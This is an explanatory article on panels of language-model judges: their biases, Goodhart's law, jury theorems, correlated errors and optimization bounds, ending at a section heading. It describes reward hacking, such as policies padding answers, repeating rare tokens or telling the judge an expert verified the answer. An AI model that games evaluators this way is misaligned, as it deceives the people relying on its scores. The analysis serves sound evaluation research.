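# How Reliable Panels of Model Judges Are for Scoring Language Model Outputs, and How Goodhart's Law Defeats Them

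## Model judges, panels and Goodhart's law

A model judge is a language model that scores the output of another model. Developers use judges where no program can check an answer (a summary, an essay, a piece of medical advice) and where having people read everything would take too long or cost too much. The scores rank systems on leaderboards, determine which of several drafts a user sees, and serve as the reward from which a model learns in training. A panel, which some papers call an ensemble or a jury, is two or more judges plus a rule that combines their scores or votes into one. Developers hope that one judge will catch what another misses. The main reason to doubt that this is enough is Goodhart's law, the principle that a score can track quality well until somebody optimizes for it.

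### The forms of a verdict

Some judges are ordinary chat models with instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, reprints an influential early judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge receives a question and two answers, and must write a short comparison and give a verdict of A, B or tie. Other judges are reward models, which are language models with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Developers usually train them on pairs of answers that people have ranked.

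Suppose a user asks why the Moon always shows Earth the same face, and a model replies, "The Moon turns on its axis once per orbit, so the same side always points toward us." This is correct, but it leaves out that Earth's tidal pull slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched.

A pointwise judge grades this answer alone on a scale, perhaps 7 out of 10. A pairwise judge compares it with a rival ("The Moon does not rotate") and picks the better one, here the first. If the rival is the answer the user would otherwise have received, it serves as a counterfactual baseline, and the verdict shows whether the new answer improves on it. Either kind of judge can also use a reference answer written in advance. The verdict then depends heavily on the reference. The Moon answer passes against "its rotation and its orbit take the same time", but a strict judge might fail it against "tidal locking".

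A rubric splits the verdict into criteria with weights. For the Moon question these might be:

- states that rotation and orbit take equal time (weight 5): met
- explains the tidal pull (weight 3): not met
- claims that the Moon does not rotate (weight −2): absent

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to turn such a list into one number. The score is the total weight of the good criteria that the answer meets and the bad ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs throughout. The Moon answer gets (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. An empty reply would get 0.2 because it contains no falsehood.

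People rarely write large numbers of rubrics by hand. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), two OpenAI models used reference answers to write 7 to 20 rubric items for each prompt, and labeled each item essential, important, optional or pitfall. A rubric narrows the judge's task, but a mistake in it affects every judge that uses it.

### Ranking, selection and training

The harm a judging error does depends on how much optimization pressure the score is under. That pressure is lowest when the score only ranks finished systems, because an error then puts a system in the wrong place but doesn't change what any model writes. This no longer holds once a developer uses the ranking to choose between versions of a model, since the score is then being used for selection.

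Best-of-n selection optimizes harder for the judge's score. The policy, meaning the model that writes the outputs, produces n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If the judge overrates one of sixteen answers, that error can be enough to get it selected. Selection doesn't change the policy itself, though, which limits how far the outputs can move from what the policy normally writes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and the optimized policy give to the same text. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 raises it only from about 6 to about 10.

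Reinforcement learning puts the most optimization pressure on the judge, because it changes the model itself. The model answers a batch of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The updated model then answers a new batch, and the process often repeats for thousands of batches. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n for a similar gain. The claim that reinforcement learning applies the most pressure therefore rests more on how it works than on measured divergence.

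A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update. If four answers to the Moon question score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely.

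This calculation removes some judging errors and magnifies others. If a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, subtracting the mean cancels the error. But dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large advantage. If the four scores were 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the last answer would get an advantage of +1.7, more than the clear winner got in the example above, even though it scored only 0.01 higher than the others. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division because it gives extra weight to groups whose scores barely differ.

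The proxy score is the score that selection or training optimizes. To check whether quality also improves, researchers measure a separate gold score, such as an exact answer check, human labels or a stronger judge, which they don't use for selection or training. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

### Known biases of a single judge

The MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to ignore most of the things that bias model judges: the order of the answers, their length, and the names of the assistants that wrote them.

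The order in which two answers appear can change a model judge's verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the two answers in each of the 419 deliberately tricky comparisons in LLMBar. The weakest of their eight main judges, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, changed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, still changed 14.7%.

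Verdicts can flip with the order more often when the two texts are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of equal length, and between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped when the order was swapped. The judges mostly favored whichever summary was next to the source article, so the direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and having the judge assess each criterion separately cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. A GRPO group consists of several answers by one model to one prompt, so it probably resembles these summaries more than it resembles LLMBar.

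To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues added a fixed string of harmless padding to answers. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the small Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Because padding adds no content, this is a cleaner test than counting how often the longer text wins. Zarei and colleagues used that count and found that the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, and 57% after they held all summaries to a common length budget. Some of the 74% may be deserved, since a longer summary can hold more information, but the study had no human labels to check this.

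The evidence on self-preference is more mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four companies answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and then each ranked all eight answers with the names removed. Every model favored its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed the same answers. Because the gap compares rankings of the same answers, their quality alone can't explain it.

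Zarei and colleagues, however, found no overall self-preference, though only one of their four judges had also written summaries. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which models make selections instead of writing prose, and self-preference disappeared under blind judging. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, regardless of which model had made it. One possible explanation for all three results, though this is a guess, is that a judge responds to a familiar style or shares the writer's standards for a good answer, and a selection without prose shows little of either. The medical study also found that revealing the authors' names slightly weakened self-preference, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of labels.

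Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from models have little noise but a lot of bias. This matters for panels because averaging is good at removing noise.

### Rules for combining a panel

In a hypothetical panel, three judges each score answers from 0 to 1 and accept any answer they score at least 0.5. They give one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all three give another answer 0.6.

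| Rule | How it works | Scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | Scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average the scores | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Majority | accept if more than half accept | accept | accept |
| Minimum | keep the lowest score | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Unanimity | accept only if all accept | reject | accept |
| Mean less a penalty | subtract a multiple of the judges' disagreement | 0.24 | 0.6 |

The last row subtracts one standard deviation, but a developer can choose a larger or smaller multiple. The two answers have the same mean score. The minimum, unanimity and the penalty all count the low score of 0.1 against the answer, which makes sense if an answer that exploits one judge tends to fail with another. However, a single harsh or confused judge can then cause a good answer to score poorly or be rejected. Because every judge must approve, unanimity lowers the false-positive rate, the share of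 bad outputs that the panel accepts, but also rejects more good ones.

None of the five rules helps with a shared error, one that all or most of the judges make on the same output. If all three judges give an answer 0.9 because it is padded, every rule passes it. Judges whose errors are statistically independent would seldom share an error, but judges from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Yang and colleagues found that their juries had little to gain from extra votes because the judges' errors were correlated.

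### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes." The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways this happens and noted that they often occur together. Any of the four counts as a Goodhart failure. When a policy exploits its judge, the failure is usually called reward hacking.

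In **regressional Goodhart**, choosing the highest score partly selects for noise, because even an unbiased judge makes random errors. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected real gain is the apparent gain times V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error)), where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a best-of-n winner that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls it the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for the score. The discount corrects expectations, but applying the same discount to every answer doesn't change which one wins. Averaging independent judges helps more because it reduces the error itself. In this simple case, the gold score still rises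 with the proxy, but more slowly.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization produces answers unlike the ordinary ones on which developers checked the judge. Suppose that among ordinary answers the longer one is always better. A reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained against it will keep adding words long after they stop helping. Gao and colleagues saw their optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable, and they expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the eventual fall in the gold score. The link between score and quality can also break abruptly. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because an artifact of the reward model's training gives those tokens a high score, a flaw that tests on normal prose would not have revealed.

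**Causal Goodhart** occurs when optimization acts on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful writers check their facts and also cite sources, so a judge that gives credit for citations will sort existing answers fairly well. But a policy trained on that judge's scores may add citations without checking facts. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions that change how outputs are produced, and hold that selection alone produces only the first two variants. By that definition, causal Goodhart can affect reinforcement learning but not best-of-n. Gao and colleagues also apply the term to selection, and expect the effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

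In the **adversarial** variant, an agent games the measure to serve its own goals. For example, a policy might end its answer by assuring the judge that an expert has already verified everything above. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Reinforcement learning follows the same pattern, since the developer makes the judge's score the policy's goal and leaves the policy to find the easiest way to raise it. Whether a policy that finds such a sentence by trial and error is really an adversary seems mostly a matter of definition, and the score goes up either way. Gao and colleagues set this variant aside in 2022 because their models, of the GPT-3 generation, were too weak for such strategies. They warned that their results might not hold for stronger models, and this warning applies to current models, which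 are far stronger.

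## Theory: when several judges are more reliable than one

No rule for combining scores removes an error that all the judges share, so the value of a panel depends on how independent its judges' errors are. The classic result comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 analyzed groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his theorem in modern form. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority is right more often as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

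Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time about whether an answer is acceptable, and the judges make mistakes independently. A majority of three judges is then right 78% of the time. With nine judges, the probability that at least five are right is 90%, and with 25 judges, the majority is right 98% of the time. Accuracy rises with the number of judges because, when mistakes are independent, more than half of the judges are seldom wrong about the same answer.

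The condition on competence matters because voting can amplify the judges' errors as well as their accuracy. If nine independent judges are each right only 30% of the time, their majority is right only 10% of the time. A panel of unequal judges can also be worse than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently, the majority is right 79% of the time. A developer who knew which judge was best would do better to use it alone.

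Independence is the condition that language models are more likely to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes correlate votes even when no voter influences another, so judges that never see each other's verdicts can still make correlated errors. For example, human jurors may all hear the same misleading witness. Model judges read the same answer under the same rubric and have probably learned from much of the same text, so an answer that misleads one is more likely to mislead the others.

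A judge that is right 70% of the time overall might be right 80% of the time on five questions out of six, but only 20% of the time on the sixth, where the wrong answer is a popular misconception. If nine such judges err independently within each type of question, their majority is right on 98% of the ordinary questions and 2% of the misleading ones. That makes 82% overall, compared with 90% under Condorcet's conditions. A larger panel of the same kind can't exceed 83%, the share of questions that are not misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann have proved a general theorem of this form, in which majorities still improve with size, but even a very large group remains fallible because it can do no better than the evidence and influences its members share.

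Asking one judge many times has a similar limit. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of a vote among independent samples from one model converges to the share of items on which the model's most common answer is correct. Repetition removes the randomness in the judge's verdicts but does not correct the verdict on items where its most common answer is wrong.

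### The effective number of judges

Many panels average scores instead of counting votes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how correlated errors make such a panel less reliable. A judge's error on an answer is its score minus the answer's true quality. Suppose each judge's errors average zero and have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors.

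The panel's error is the mean of J individual errors. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² each, and J(J − 1) ordered pairs of judges, whose covariances average ρσ². Therefore:

Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

As J grows, the first term in the parentheses approaches zero and the second approaches ρ, so averaging can reduce the variance toward ρσ² but not below it.

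A panel of independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the actual panel:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

A panel of J judges with average correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. For positive ρ, this number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families. Those nine judges are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

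| Judges in the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

By this measure, three independent judges would be more reliable than a thousand judges whose errors correlate at 0.39. A developer with such a panel gains much more from lowering the correlation ρ than from adding judges. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten people from one street gives less information than interviewing ten from different streets.

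An effective number of 2.2 describes the variance of an average but doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate that accuracy for a model in which each judge compares a hidden score with a cutoff. The hidden score combines a component shared by the whole panel with one specific to that judge. If each judge is right with probability p, above one half, and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the majority vote of an infinitely large panel is still wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, this minimum error rate is 23%, compared with 30% for a single judge. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same minimum, which approaches zero only as the correlation does.

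The hidden correlation is usually higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes, and confusing the two can cause large errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports that an early version of the analysis confused them. That version appeared to show that 67 models all failed together 32 times as often as a standard model predicted, when the correct figure was about 2.5 times.

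### When every judge must approve

Shared errors weaken a unanimity rule more than they weaken averaging. If three judges each accept 20% of bad answers and 90% of good ones, and their errors are independent, all three accept a bad answer 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time and a good one 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The panel's false-positive rate is then 1/25 of a single judge's, but the panel also rejects 27% of the good answers.

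Now suppose that one bad answer in ten fools all three judges, perhaps because it cites an invented study in a convincing format. Their errors on the other bad answers are still independent. If each judge's overall rate is still 20%, it must accept about 11% of these other answers. The panel then accepts 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³, or about 10% of all bad answers, more than twelve times as many as before. Testing the judges one at a time would not reveal the change, because each still accepts 20%. Adding judges would barely help, since a panel of ten would also accept about 10%.

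| Rule | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted, independent errors | Bad answers accepted, one in ten fools all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority rejects 24 percentage points more of the good answers, whether the judges' errors are independent or shared. It also rejects almost 10 points more of the bad answers when errors are independent, but only 3 points more with the shared error. If good and bad answers are equally common, unanimity is the better rule under independence once accepting a bad answer is 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. With the shared error, it has to be more than 8 times as harmful. Li and Hai prove that correlation always raises unanimity's false-positive rate above its rate under independence. They also show that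 stricter rules become optimal as bad answers become more common or more harmful.

The shared error can make unanimous approval weaker evidence than a split vote. In the example, the judges split two to one in favor of 24.3% of good answers and 3.0% of bad ones, so this vote is 8.2 times as likely for a good answer as for a bad one. They unanimously approve 72.9% of good answers and 10.1% of bad ones, which makes unanimous approval 7.2 times as likely for a good answer. The split vote is stronger evidence because the dissent shows that the answer isn't one of the bad ones that fool all three judges. Li and Hai find that the same reversal can occur in their model when errors are more correlated on bad answers than on good ones.

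Chen proves that, for three or more judges, the joint failure rate cannot be calculated from the correlations between pairs of judges. In the example, each judge accepts 20% of bad answers and each pair jointly accepts 11%, which makes the correlation 0.44. Given those figures, all three judges could jointly accept anywhere from 2.2% to 11.1% of the bad answers. At the low end, when two judges accept a bad answer, the third usually rejects it. A developer who relies on unanimity therefore has to count joint failures directly, on answers whose quality is known. Chen also notes that the joint failure rate limits every rule that picks among the judges' own verdicts, because no vote or weighting can pick a correct verdict when all of them are wrong.

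The gap matters more when a policy gets several attempts. Suppose it writes sixteen bad answers to a prompt, and each has the same independent chance of passing. If the judges' errors are independent, the probability that at least one answer passes all three judges is 12%. If their errors are correlated, so that about one bad answer in ten passes all three, that probability is 82%.

### Shared error and disagreement

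Afrin and Shihab analyze optimization by splitting the judges' errors into parts. They set aside any leniency toward a whole prompt, because it can't change which answer wins. What remains is error that varies from answer to answer. In their simplest version, judge j's error on an answer is c + uⱼ. The shared part c is the same for all judges, and uⱼ is judge j's own. If all the parts are independent of one another, then:

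Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. It doesn't include the shared part, c, because c shifts every score and the mean by the same amount.

For example, two panels might have nine judges each, all with an error variance of 1. In the first panel, the errors are independent, so the mean error has a variance of 0.11 and the expected disagreement is 0.89. In the second, ρ is 0.39, so the mean error has a variance of 0.46 and the expected disagreement is 0.54. The panel whose judges disagree more therefore has the more accurate average, and a developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the worse panel. The rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement would likewise penalize the more accurate panel more.

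Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can show how large their shared error is. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If h is any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, then adding h to each answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. The same scores are therefore consistent with shared errors of different sizes.

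For example, suppose a panel gives answer A an average score of 0.8 and answer B an average of 0.5. These averages may match the answers' true quality. But the panel would give the same scores if A deserved 0.5, B deserved 0.8, and all the judges shared a bias that raised A's score by 0.3 and lowered B's by 0.3. The differences between individual judges would also be the same, so we can't tell from the scores whether the panel picked the better answer.

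To separate the judges' shared error from real differences in quality, a developer needs either an outside measure of quality (a gold score) or an assumption about the structure of the errors. But noise in the gold score makes the judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Researchers estimate each judge's error by subtracting the gold score from the judge's score, so any error in the gold score shifts all the estimates by the same amount. Suppose nine independent judges each have an error variance of 1, and the gold score has a noise variance of 0.25. The judges' estimated errors then correlate at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the panel appears to contain about 3.5 effective judges instead of nine.

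This calculation assumes that the noise in the gold measure is unrelated to the judges' errors. When a stronger language model supplies the gold score, the bias can run the other way, because any mistake that model shares with the panel cancels in the subtraction and makes the panel look better than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve the problem. They consider an exact check and a judge from outside the panel a more credible pair than two similar language models.

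### How much selection inflates the score

Suppose a panel does the scoring in best-of-n selection, with K candidates. The winner's score exceeds its quality by the panel's error on that one answer, and this can't be larger than the panel's largest error among all K candidates. Afrin and Shihab use this to prove that, apart from any leniency toward the whole prompt, the panel overrates the winner on average by at most

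√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm and v, in the simplest case, is the variance of the panel's mean error.

The proof raises e to the power of λ times each candidate's error, for any positive number λ. The K results are positive, so the largest is smaller than their sum. Each result averages at most e^(λ²v/2) if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound √(2v log K).

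The table shows this calculation for K = 32 and judges whose individual errors have a variance of 1. The last two columns give expected results, not bounds, assuming that errors and true quality are both normally distributed and that quality has a variance of 1, as in Afrin and Shihab's simulations.

| Panel | v | Upper bound on overrating | Expected overrating | Expected quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
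| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| Nine judges, ρ = 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The lost quality is the difference in quality between the winner and the best candidate in the batch. Its bound is twice the bound on overrating, because a panel can overrate the winner and underrate the best candidate at the same time. Both bounds are loose. Across 120 simulated combinations of panel size, correlation and K, average overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and average lost quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

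The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, increasing by a factor of only 1.4 from 32 candidates to 1,024. If the assumptions hold, nine judges with ρ = 0.39 have the same bound at about 1,900 candidates as one judge has at 32, so even a correlated panel allows best-of-n to use many more candidates. Nine independent judges would reach that bound only at about 35 trillion.

Those assumptions are fairly strong. The judges' scores must be on a common scale, and the candidates must come from the distribution for which the developer has established how the errors behave, though they don't have to be independent of each other. The errors must also have light tails, and measuring their variance isn't enough to show that they do. A reward model that wildly overrates rare tokens, as in extremal Goodhart, violates this condition. Afrin and Shihab offer a separate guarantee for bounded scores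 that doesn't assume light tails, but it requires far more labeled data than they had.

The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centered on zero and light-tailed given the search's full history. This condition is hard to justify for reinforcement learning, where past scores change the policy, and Afrin and Shihab say their result does not cover training in which it fails. The normal model behind the table's last two columns produces only regressional Goodhart, so it can't explain a fall in the gold score.

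### Training against a growing panel

A different result applies to training. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study a policy that maximizes its average score minus a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from the starting model. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the proof above.) The best possible policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

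This form shows why small errors matter in training. If a judge scores an answer 0.2 too high, the answer's probability relative to the others rises by a factor of e^(0.2/λ). That factor is 1.2 when λ = 1, 7.4 when λ = 0.1, and 55 when λ = 0.05.

In their theorem on ensembles, the panel is n reward models drawn independently from one distribution, for instance by repeating the same training procedure, and the policy is trained on the models' mean score. As n grows, the gold score of the best policy for this panel converges to that of the best policy for the distribution's average judge. The expected gap between the two gold scores shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of judges halves the bound on the gap.

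The proof first shows that the mean of n independent draws differs from the distribution's average by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It then shows that when two sets of scores are close, the policies that score highest under each must have similar gold scores.

The value of this convergence depends on the average judge. If the average judge matches the gold score, the policy approaches the one the developer would have obtained with perfect scores. If the average judge is biased, the policy approaches the best policy for the biased scores. Suppose every training run produces a reward model that gives an unearned 0.2 for including citations. With λ = 0.1, the policy will favor answers with citations by the same factor of 7.4, however many reward models there are. Only a stronger penalty or better judges would reduce that factor. The average judge's bias corresponds to c in the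 analysis of selection, and the differences between training runs correspond to u.

The 1/√n rate also omits a constant factor that can be very large. In the worst case it is e^(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute score. With B = 1, the constant is about 7 for λ = 1 but almost 5 billion for λ = 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence as the panel grows, but when the penalty is weak, a panel of practical size may still be far from the limit. Real panels may do much better than the worst case.

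Two of the assumptions also limit how directly the theorem applies. The first is that the judges are independent draws from one distribution. A panel of models from several companies doesn't meet this assumption, so the theorem fits repeated training runs better. The second is that the policy is the best possible one. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n came close to the best trade-off between score and KL divergence, but GRPO and two other common training methods fell well short of it.

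### The size of the shared error

All of these results take the amount of shared error as given. Nine judges are as reliable as five independent ones if ρ is 0.1, but only as reliable as 1.4 if it is 0.7, and the theory doesn't show which value is more plausible. Estimating ρ requires comparing the judges' verdicts with labels from outside the panel, because their scores alone aren't enough. Even a careful measurement on ordinary answers may understate the shared error for a policy in training, because optimization favors answers on which the judges' errors coincide.

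## Tests against human labels: how independent the judges in a panel are

The outside labels usually come from people, who grade the same fixed outputs as the judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported the comparison that made panels popular. Most developers at the time used one large judge, usually GPT-4. Verga and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's own Command R.

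### Three small judges against one large judge

On three question-answering datasets, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The panel's verdict was the majority vote. Cohere's annotators judged the same answers, and Verga and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the judges and the annotators. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a fourth test, the judges scored chatbot answers, and the panel averaged their scores. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the resulting ranking of chatbots and their ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

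| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every test. It also cost seven to eight times less, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Its errors also varied less between the systems under test. On a harder version of HotpotQA, the differences between the panel's accuracy estimates and the human figures had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

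Some of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to "overthink" and to ignore whether answers were true in the outside world, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's. They suspect it had been using its own knowledge when the task was only to match an answer to a reference. Each of the small judges also beat GPT-4 on its own on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

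Comparing the panel with its own members is therefore a better test of pooling. On the three question-answering datasets, the panel's kappa was 0.02 to 0.03 higher than its members' average. It ranged from 0.006 below the best member's kappa to 0.014 above it. So pooling helped a little, but these figures don't measure how independent the three judges were.

### Nine judges and 100 human labels per item

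Kohli measured the judges' independence directly, in the study that supplied the correlation of 0.39 in the section on theory. The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They classified items from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labeled each item. Two of its three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, some people would say that "A musician performs for an audience" follows from "A man plays guitar on a stage," and others would say that there might be no audience. The third, AlphaNLI, asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations.

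Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is known. Of the four tests, the RewardBench test is closest to how model judges are usually used.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
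|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of these. On the other 29, nine models from seven families all gave the same wrong label. Unanimous independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, in which the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

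The expected accuracy of 94% depends on how Kohli treats difficulty. If some items are hard for everybody, judges will tend to fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common, and it would be unfair to blame the panel for that. Kohli's null model, the calculation of what independent judges would achieve, allows for this in three steps:

1. It sorts the items into three equal groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
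2. Within each group, it records how often each judge gives each label when the correct label is, say, "contradicts."
3. For every item, it draws nine votes at random from these records, one per judge and each independently of the others, and takes the majority. It does this 10,000 times.

The simulated judges are therefore as accurate as the real ones on both easy and hard items and confuse the same labels, but they have no further tendency to fail on the same items. Shared difficulty, measured this way, explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI. With ten difficulty groups instead of three, it explained 13.5%, and on every dataset at least 66% of the gap remained unexplained. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

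One objection is that human disagreement is only a stand-in for what makes an item hard for a model. An item that people find easy may contain a word that misleads every model, and under the null model that counts as shared error. This seems right, because a panel meant to match human judgment fails on such an item whatever the reason. The gold label is a more serious worry, because where people are split 45 to 40 to 15, a judge that picks the second most common label hasn't clearly made a mistake. But the effective number of judges was only 2.67 even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

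Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random, and these were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. On MNLI, the formula for the effective number of votes implies a correlation between people of about 0.08, which comes entirely from some items being more contentious than others. The correlation between the models was almost five times as high.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the verdicts more random barely changed the effective number of judges, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

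### The best judge and the average judge

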